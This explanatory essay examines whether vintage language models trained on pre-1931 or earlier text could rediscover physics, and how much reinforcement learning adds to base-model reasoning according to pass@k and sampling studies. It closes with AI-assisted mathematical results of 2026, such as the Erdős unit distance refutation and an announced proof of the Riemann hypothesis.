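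A model trained only on text from before a chosen date is called a *vintage model*, a name that comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Several now exist. The table gives their losses on text from before and after each model's cutoff, taken from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM. The losses are in bits per byte so that models with different tokens can be compared.

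| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Loss before cutoff | Loss after cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 (modern, tuned for chat) | 2023 | 8 | up to 15,000 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

The loss rises by 30% to 42% after the cutoff for every model in the table, including Llama, so later text is about as hard to predict for a modern model as for the vintage ones. The vintage models differ in having a higher loss on text from their own period. The comparison is rough because the texts differ from model to model.

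*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens.

### talkie-1930

The largest of these models is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test. Levine et al. suggest other tests, such as whether it could arrive at Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the helicopter patent of 1935, but report no results on these.

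They did measure how well the model predicts later history, by calculating its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This only partly measures how well the model can predict later events. A description of the moon landing contains "Apollo" and "Armstrong", and even a model that assigned a high probability to people reaching the moon would assign a low probability to those names. A better test would separate the words that depend on foresight from those that depend on having read reports of the event.

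The programming experiment is closer to a test of reasoning. Levine and colleagues showed talkie and smaller vintage models a few example functions in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem from a standard programming test. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the larger vintage models did somewhat better than the smaller ones.

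Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The best result came from a prompt that included a function for encoding a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. talkie changed one plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function. It must have learned something about the notation and about undoing an operation from books written before there were computers to program. That is real generalisation, but it takes a single step, and with 100 attempts some successes may have been luck.

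Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equal on basic language understanding and arithmetic. So it seems a model can learn the basics well enough from old text, and the quality of that text probably explains part of the remaining difference.

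The quality of the text is very poor because it comes from scans of printed pages. On a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the scanning software turned "the people" into "^he people" and garbled whole lines. Levine and colleagues found that training on such scans was only 30% as efficient as training on the same books typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse for a model meant to read only old texts.

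Modern facts still get into the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a 1960s edition of an old book may carry a new introduction. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks may even have flattened its measured surprise at the events of the 1940s. They are a serious problem for a test of discovery, because one editor's footnote about curved space could spoil it.

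### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, also called GPT-1900, has a better cutoff date for testing 20th-century physics, because it comes before special relativity and nearly all of quantum theory. But the model is small and was trained on less than a tenth as much text as talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a clearly higher loss for GPT-1900 than for talkie, even on text from before GPT-1900's cutoff. A model that still predicts Victorian prose rather poorly is unlikely to work through a long argument about radiation, so we could learn little about larger models from its failures in physics.

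In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* also reported a larger model in training. No vintage model larger than talkie seems to have come out since. The newer releases cover other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* presents models trained on a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese.

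The supply of old text also limits how large these models can usefully get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5. That model, which powered the original ChatGPT, did very badly on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems. A 1911 cutoff would leave even less text. To reason like the best models of 2026, a vintage model would need better ways of learning from limited text or a lot of later training.

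### Zahavy's argument that prediction can't get there

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model would fail even with enough text. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's classification of reasoning. *Deduction* applies a known rule to a case. *Induction* finds a rule from many cases and their results. *Abduction* invents an explanation for a single puzzling fact. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but says they have no mechanism for abduction.

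The argument depends on the state of physics when Einstein began. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and Zahavy counts one known anomaly, a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers attributed the shift to the pull of an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, rather than to a flaw in the theory.

Einstein was suspicious of something Newton's theory got right. An object has one mass that resists being pushed and another that gravity pulls on, and nothing in the theory requires them to be equal. Experiments had shown that they are, to within about one part in a billion. Einstein imagined falling freely in a lift, where he would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. This *equivalence principle* became the starting point of general relativity.

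Zahavy's point is very strong in terms of loss. A predictor that treats the two masses as equal makes no errors, so explaining why they are equal would not lower its loss. Mercury's extra shift is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which anyone compiling a table can add by hand. General relativity would have reduced loss by practically zero bits per token on the text of 1911, using the same kind of accounting as for facts and sums earlier.

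Zahavy concludes that physical experience is the missing ingredient. Einstein could imagine how falling feels, but a system trained on words can't. It would therefore need a model of the physical world that it can see and act in.

### Does it follow?

Zahavy is probably right that the data on gravity would not have pushed a predictor towards general relativity, but that doesn't rule out a predictor getting there another way. Training rewards a model for predicting all sorts of text, including text by scientists who noticed coincidences and invented explanations for them. A model that learned to continue such arguments well might do the same for a coincidence that nobody had explained. Whether it generalises that far depends on what networks learn, which the loss on 1911 text doesn't measure.

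The old text also contained a contradiction that a careful reader could find without new data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity, published in 1905, no influence travels faster than light. The reader could see that one of the two theories had to change. Working out which one, and how, takes long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't obviously require a body.

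Several critics dispute that physical experience is necessary, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of them. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, from special relativity and quantum field theory. That route wasn't open in 1911, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal, and that the equivalence principle may be an example.

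Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed units of size $E=h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ a new constant. He did not need to imagine falling to reach this idea. By their account, the older physics implied that a hot object radiates infinite energy, and Planck had to abandon one of its assumptions. They think language models would fail here too, because being wrong has no physical consequences for a model whose weights no longer change. As evidence, they cite results in which a model's uncertainty hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. These results show that models can be badly overconfident, as can people who make discoveries.

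Their history leaves out that Planck was responding to measurements. In 1900, new data on long-wavelength radiation had shown that the accepted formula was wrong, and he found one that fitted before he worked out the assumption that would justify it. So quantum theory began with the kind of prediction error that general relativity lacked. That makes quantum theory a fairer test of what prediction can discover, and the test suits a model with a cutoff of 1900 better than one with a cutoff of 1911.

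### What a failure would show

A failure by any current vintage model would show very little, because the models are small, the scans are full of errors, and modern models of the same size would not be expected to invent theories either. Nearly all of the thousands of physicists who could read the journals of 1911 would also have failed Hassabis's test, so a model that failed it might still reason as well as a good professor.

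Breaking the test into steps would be more useful than a single pass or fail, because it would show where the model gets stuck. One could first give a vintage model the equivalence principle and ask what it implies for a ray of light crossing a falling lift, which is that the ray must bend. Zahavy would expect a good enough model to manage this, since it is deduction. If it did, one could take the principle away and describe only the coincidence between the two masses. Whoever writes the hints has to avoid pointing at the facts that turned out to matter.

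Hassabis's date complicates things. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read both papers, so it would be finishing the theory from a point where the jump that interests Zahavy had already happened. To test that jump, the text should stop before 1907. (The papers are in German, so a model trained only on English might have missed them.)

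### What a success would show

If a vintage model did produce general relativity, the obvious first question would be whether it had seen a leak. The next would be how many other theories it had produced. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, analyse this for statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each one a model offers has a probability $\gamma$ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is

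$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=1/2$ that is one discovery per falsehood, and at $\gamma=1\%$ it is one per 99 falsehoods. A historian of physics could immediately pick the right theory out of 100, but only by already knowing which one it is. Without an experiment or a good argument for choosing that theory, the model wouldn't really have made the discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether models could make actual, though modest, discoveries. The models proposed chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and a proposal counted only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's training cutoff. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training set appeared exactly once. In the paper's theory, a large share of such facts is a sign that many similar ones remain unseen. This fits breadth of expertise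 better than depth of reasoning, because the new compounds are closely related to known ones.

General relativity would be much more than that. But even a clean success would not meet the definition of reasoning *deeper than any author*, because Einstein wrote some of the pre-1911 text and later reached the theory himself. The model would have matched the deepest author, which is already far more than the breadth view predicts.

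It is unclear whether prediction alone explains what talkie can do, because the version that people can chat with had a good deal of later training. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred, which raised the judge's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

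They admit that this has a modern influence on talkie. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. A judge trained on texts about relativity might also favour answers that lean towards it, without anyone intending this. The base model, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers separately, is free of this influence, and it could be tested for discovery by having it continue an essay that sets out the problem. If only the chat version passed, nobody could tell how much of its success came from the old books and how much from Claude.

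## What reinforcement learning adds to a text predictor

Nobody could tell which stage of training gave talkie's chat version a particular ability, and the same problem affects almost every finished product. The best reasoning models have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Text prediction deserves more credit for their depth of reasoning if that stage mostly brings out reasoning the base model could already do than if it builds reasoning that wasn't there before.

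### Learning from graded attempts

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answers, as with maths problems that have a numerical answer. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight, each with reasoning and a final answer. The checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ignores the reasoning. A popular method called GRPO then scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards $r$ of the whole group:

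$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, each of those scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less. The model then moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. (The experiments that rewarded thoughts for making the next token of ordinary text more probable worked in much the same way, with a different reward.)

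If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four methods failed on a task that the base model never solved, but worked when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

Even when the model succeeds, it learns little for the effort. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever points out that the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that this one grade is then applied to every step. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most 1 bit of information, and about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In text prediction, the model gets a correction at every token.

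### One attempt or many

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing a large number of attempts, $k$, therefore gives a better idea of what a model can do at all than a single attempt, which shows what it usually does.

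Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The maths problems ranged from school exercises to the AIME, an American competition. They also tested programming and maths problems with pictures, but the starting models in those tests had already had some training after pretraining.

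The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, then pulled ahead. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

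| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 steps the model was much more reliable, but it could solve slightly fewer problems. This narrowing didn't occur on every benchmark, even in this study. On MATH500, a standard selection of 500 problems from MATH, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

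"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" argues that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning was already present in their base models. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 plus four more. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as it gave the more likely of its own solutions, although this comparison covered only two problems.

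A model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This is called *distillation*, and it is next-token prediction on better text. Here prediction widened the range of problems a model could solve, and reinforcement learning didn't. (R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so the question then moves to R1's own base model.)

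### Did the base model reason or guess?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time, so much of a high pass@k could be due to luck.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were just guessing by reading their solutions to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six. On school-level problems, the base model had one for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming as the number of attempts grew, and guesses are unlikely to pass a set of software tests.

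An example published by Yue and colleagues shows how much the assessment of a model's reasoning depends on the grader. The problem gives the numbers of townspeople who own a ring (195), golf clubs (367), a spade (562) and sweets (all 900). It then asks how many own all four, given that 437 own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects this as impossible and starts again, which is the kind of self-correction people often credit to reinforcement learning. It eventually finds the right method and the right answer, 73. However, it adds the four groups to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel because both sums are 100 too low. Yue and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but a stricter grader would not accept it.

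Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also explain why a reward that ignores the reasoning can still improve it. As long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, attempts with sound reasoning will on average score higher than the group as a whole.

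Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks, and its mistakes also add up over a thousand attempts. The result weakens the claim that base models can solve more problems, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked the reasoning. The base model would also fall behind at 1,024 attempts if it produced a solution only once in several thousand.

### Stronger sampling from the base model

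If reinforcement learning only makes a model's more likely solutions even more likely, sampling differently should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ (they used 4) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Low-temperature sampling, the vote among chess players, does this one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose 40% of a model's answers start with "First" and continue identically, while 60% start with "Let" and split among three continuations at 20% each. With $\alpha=2$, low temperature gives "First" a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and "Let" a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$, so "Let" is more likely. Power sampling gives "First" a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and "Let" a weight of $3\times0.2^2=0.12$, so "First" is more likely, because it leads to the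 single most probable answer while the probability of "Let" is spread over three less likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates. It writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites from there and compares the two versions' probabilities to determine whether to keep the new one. It uses no checker or further training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a programming test and a set of hard science questions.

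| Method | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone gives 19 of the 29 points that reinforcement learning adds in maths, and power sampling gives 25. Karan and Du report a much better result for power sampling in programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73% and reinforcement learning scored 13%. But that model had scored 21% before reinforcement learning, so the comparison mostly shows that the training had damaged it.

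Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy, so the extra computation is not a serious objection.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the power sampling test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On the harder problems, the 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, power sampling got about 12%, compared with 15% for always choosing the most probable token and 23% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Even on MATH500, power sampling gained only two points over sampling at a moderately low temperature, while reinforcement learning gained 13. Some of the AIME failures may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens, since power sampling nearly doubled the share of attempts that ended without an answer.

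Zhang and colleagues then ran the two models side by side. They let the base model write the solution but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the combination scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%.

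This suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps. Still, 4% of an average solution here is about 250 tokens, which is enough to include the decisions that matter. A weak chess player would also improve enormously if a grandmaster overruled one move in 25, but that wouldn't show that the weak player had known how to win.

### Training for longer

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to the pessimistic results with ProRL (2025), which applied reinforcement learning for much longer and to a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model never solved, even with many attempts.

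In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so they were unlikely to be hostile to it. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

The results vary a lot by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried, so some of the expansion seems real.

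We can learn little about pure text prediction from these comparisons, because the starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In a more relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used one set of problems either for reinforcement learning or for ordinary training on written solutions. With 256 attempts, training on solutions maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

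The losses may come from current methods rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model can settle on a common wrong answer before it has sampled a rare right one. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) tests sampling more randomly on problems the model keeps failing. On one box-pushing puzzle, the base model succeeded in 4 of 128 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, four of five trained models never solved it, but with more random sampling, all five solved it. Overall, this change recovered about half of the lost tasks.

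### Teaching new combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for new skills that nobody could have written about beforehand. They taught a model what various string operations do, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16", then hid the definitions and asked it for the result of applying several in a row.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine functions when it practised on pairs of them, but not when it practised only on single functions. Practice on pairs also sharply raised its accuracy on longer chains that it had never practised. Next-token training on the model's own correct answers to the same problems had no such effect. The skill of combining functions also helped with a number puzzle, as long as the model already knew the puzzle's basic operations.

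With more attempts, the untrained model caught up on single functions and partly on pairs, as in Yue and colleagues' curves, but it did not catch up on longer chains. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is limited to reordering existing answers only on tasks the base model already does fairly well.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on single skills isn't enough for operations on data structures, and *OMEGA* had found the same for mathematical skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though it knew the individual skills. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.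 The difference may just be whether the model sometimes solved a combined problem by chance before training, since without any successes there is nothing to reward.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the most closely controlled experiment, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c". They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter within 256 tokens, and rewarded it only for getting the final letter right. Applying the rules one at a time takes too many tokens for the harder strings.

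Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test strings. Afterwards, it could solve such strings within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", which never appeared as single steps in its original training, and it reused them on later problems. Next-token training on the model's own successful attempts improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that this method also teaches the model to copy invalid steps from attempts that succeeded by luck, whereas reinforcement learning discourages steps that appear mostly in failed attempts.

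They got a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits. On seven of nine circuits, the model correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

These are new procedures, but the token limit makes them look more dramatic. The model already knew every rule and might have solved some of the hard strings the slow way with more room to write. It learned to do several dependent steps at once. These shortcuts hardly developed when the examples in earlier training rarely applied several shortening rules in a row, even if those rules appeared just as often overall.

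### Why long problems separate the models

A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the problem on $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of attempts, but has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises its accuracy per step to 97%, it succeeds on 54% of attempts. Judged by pass@256, though, the base model could already solve the problem.

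Now suppose the solution takes 100 steps. The base model succeeds about once in five billion attempts, which in practice means never. The trained model succeeds about 5% of the time, so it will probably solve the problem within 16 attempts. The improvement per step is the same as before, but now it looks like a new ability.

Real steps aren't independent, and a model may be unable to do a necessary step at all, in which case making its other steps more reliable doesn't help. But the calculation is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that their models performed differently only on longer chains. It also shows why the question of whether the base model "contains" a solution has no clear answer. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the size of that probability is what matters.

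### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that systems must learn from their own experience to exceed human knowledge, because human text contains only what people already know. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from any human games.

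Yue and colleagues cite the essay with approval, but explain why Go is a poor guide to current language models. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from nothing would almost never earn a reward. It needs text prediction to produce sensible attempts, and then it mostly explores attempts that text prediction makes likely. They suggest better exploration and letting a model repeatedly act in an environment, see what happens and try again.

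Silver and Sutton are right that when a question depends on a fact nobody has observed, someone or something has to observe it. But combining what different people have written, as in the example of the chemist and the historian, can yield new conclusions without new observations. In mathematics, the needed experience is also easy to get, because a program can check a proof without knowing the answer beforehand.

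### Dividing the credit

Text prediction teaches a model most of the individual reasoning steps, which leads to the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs to start. More prediction training can also make reinforcement learning work better. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same amount of computation.

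Searching among the base model's outputs can account for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning on problems like those in MATH500, where the right solution is often a probable one. On the AIME, it accounts for very little unless a checker can pick the one success out of hundreds of attempts. That kind of search finds solutions the base model could already write, so the reasoning in them still comes from text prediction.

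The longer chains and the shortcuts are the best evidence for new learning. Reinforcement learning made models reliable enough to finish arguments that their base models would practically never finish, and in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments it produced steps that the earlier training had never shown. This increased the depth of reasoning, using parts learned from prediction. None of these experiments shows a model reaching a conclusion that no author could reach, and most used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Sutskever said in Patel's interview that, judging by what people were saying online, companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Runs of that size may add much more than the small ones did.

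## Mathematical proofs of 2026: known methods combined or new ideas

In the experiments on reinforcement learning, no model reached a conclusion that none of the people who wrote its training text could have reached. Those models were weak by the standards of late 2026. By then, far stronger systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A computer can check that such a proof is correct, but it is much harder to tell how much of the proof is new.

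### Tao's case for breadth in March 2026

In Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said that AI tools "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". His idea of depth included staying with one hard problem, learning from each failed attempt, and inventing any missing techniques, as well as working through a long chain of steps.

Much of Tao's evidence came from the roughly 1,100 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about 50 of them, and about 600 were still open. Almost all of those 50 had practically no literature, because Erdős had posed them only once or twice and few people had tried them seriously. The solutions typically combined an obscure technique with some other published result. Then AI stopped solving problems without human help. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every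 remaining problem, and they had yielded only minor observations and a few solutions that were already in the literature.

He also warned about selection bias, since people hear about the problems that models solve. In systematic studies, a model solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems it tried, so 1,000 attempts at different problems would give 10 to 20 solutions.

According to Tao, a paper in a top journal usually concerns a problem where existing methods solve about 80% and someone has to invent a technique for the rest. Models were already good at trying these methods, but he had not yet seen them solve the rest, and following their suggestions often wasted more time than it saved.

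His other main reason was that models couldn't build on partial progress. He compared them to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, but can't grab a handhold partway up a cliff and jump again from there. Two mathematicians working together try an idea, see how it fails, change it, and gradually learn what works. A model mostly succeeded or failed outright, and a new session started with no memory of the last one.

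Tao expected some famous problems to be solved, perhaps by an indirect route that everyone had missed. He was fairly sure that settling the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. He thought people working with very powerful AI tools were more likely to find it than a model working alone.

In July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI succeeds in mathematics largely because people have spent centuries building canonical definitions, mature theories and textbooks (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*).

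### Points exactly one unit apart

By then, one of the reasons Tao gave in March looked weaker. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is chosen well. If the unit is the distance between neighbouring points, each point far enough from the edge has four partners. If the unit is five grid steps, each has twelve, because $5^2=3^2+4^2$ adds eight diagonal partners to the four along the rows and columns. Larger units whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways give still more partners, though the number per point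 grows very slowly with $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid.

Neglect might explain the earlier 50 successes, but it can't explain this one, because many specialists had worked on the problem. The best upper bound, about $n^{4/3}$ pairs, had stood since 1984. But most of the specialists probably believed the conjecture, so they may have put less effort into looking for a counterexample.

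Results of this kind don't seem to require expert guidance either. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* mentions that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used a language model to find a proof for another Erdős problem, number 1196.

The same article is mainly about the Jacobian conjecture, where a counterexample can be weak evidence of deep reasoning. The conjecture says that a map made of polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2 but which sends several points to the same place. The map fits in a single social media post, and anyone can check it with some algebra. Finding it is much harder, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its prime factors together.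 A system might find such an example by a long chain of reasoning or by trying a great many candidates, and the finished example doesn't show which method it used.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all of the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, never strays far from a simple estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$:

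$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with the generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in 1969 for a simpler analogue, in which one counts the solutions of an equation over a finite number system with $q$ elements. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but with *multiplicity* $M$, which means that its first $M-1$ derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros when each counts as many times as its multiplicity. So if there are $N$ solutions, $NM\le D$. The construction needs a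 degree of roughly $Mq+cq$, where $c$ depends on the equation, which gives

$$N\le\frac{D}{M}\approx q+\frac{cq}{M}$$

With $q=10{,}000$ and $M=1$, the error term is $10{,}000c$, which is useless. The construction works for $M$ up to about $\sqrt q$, which is 100 here, and taking $M=100$ reduces the error term to $100c$. The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis requires an error of about $\sqrt q$.

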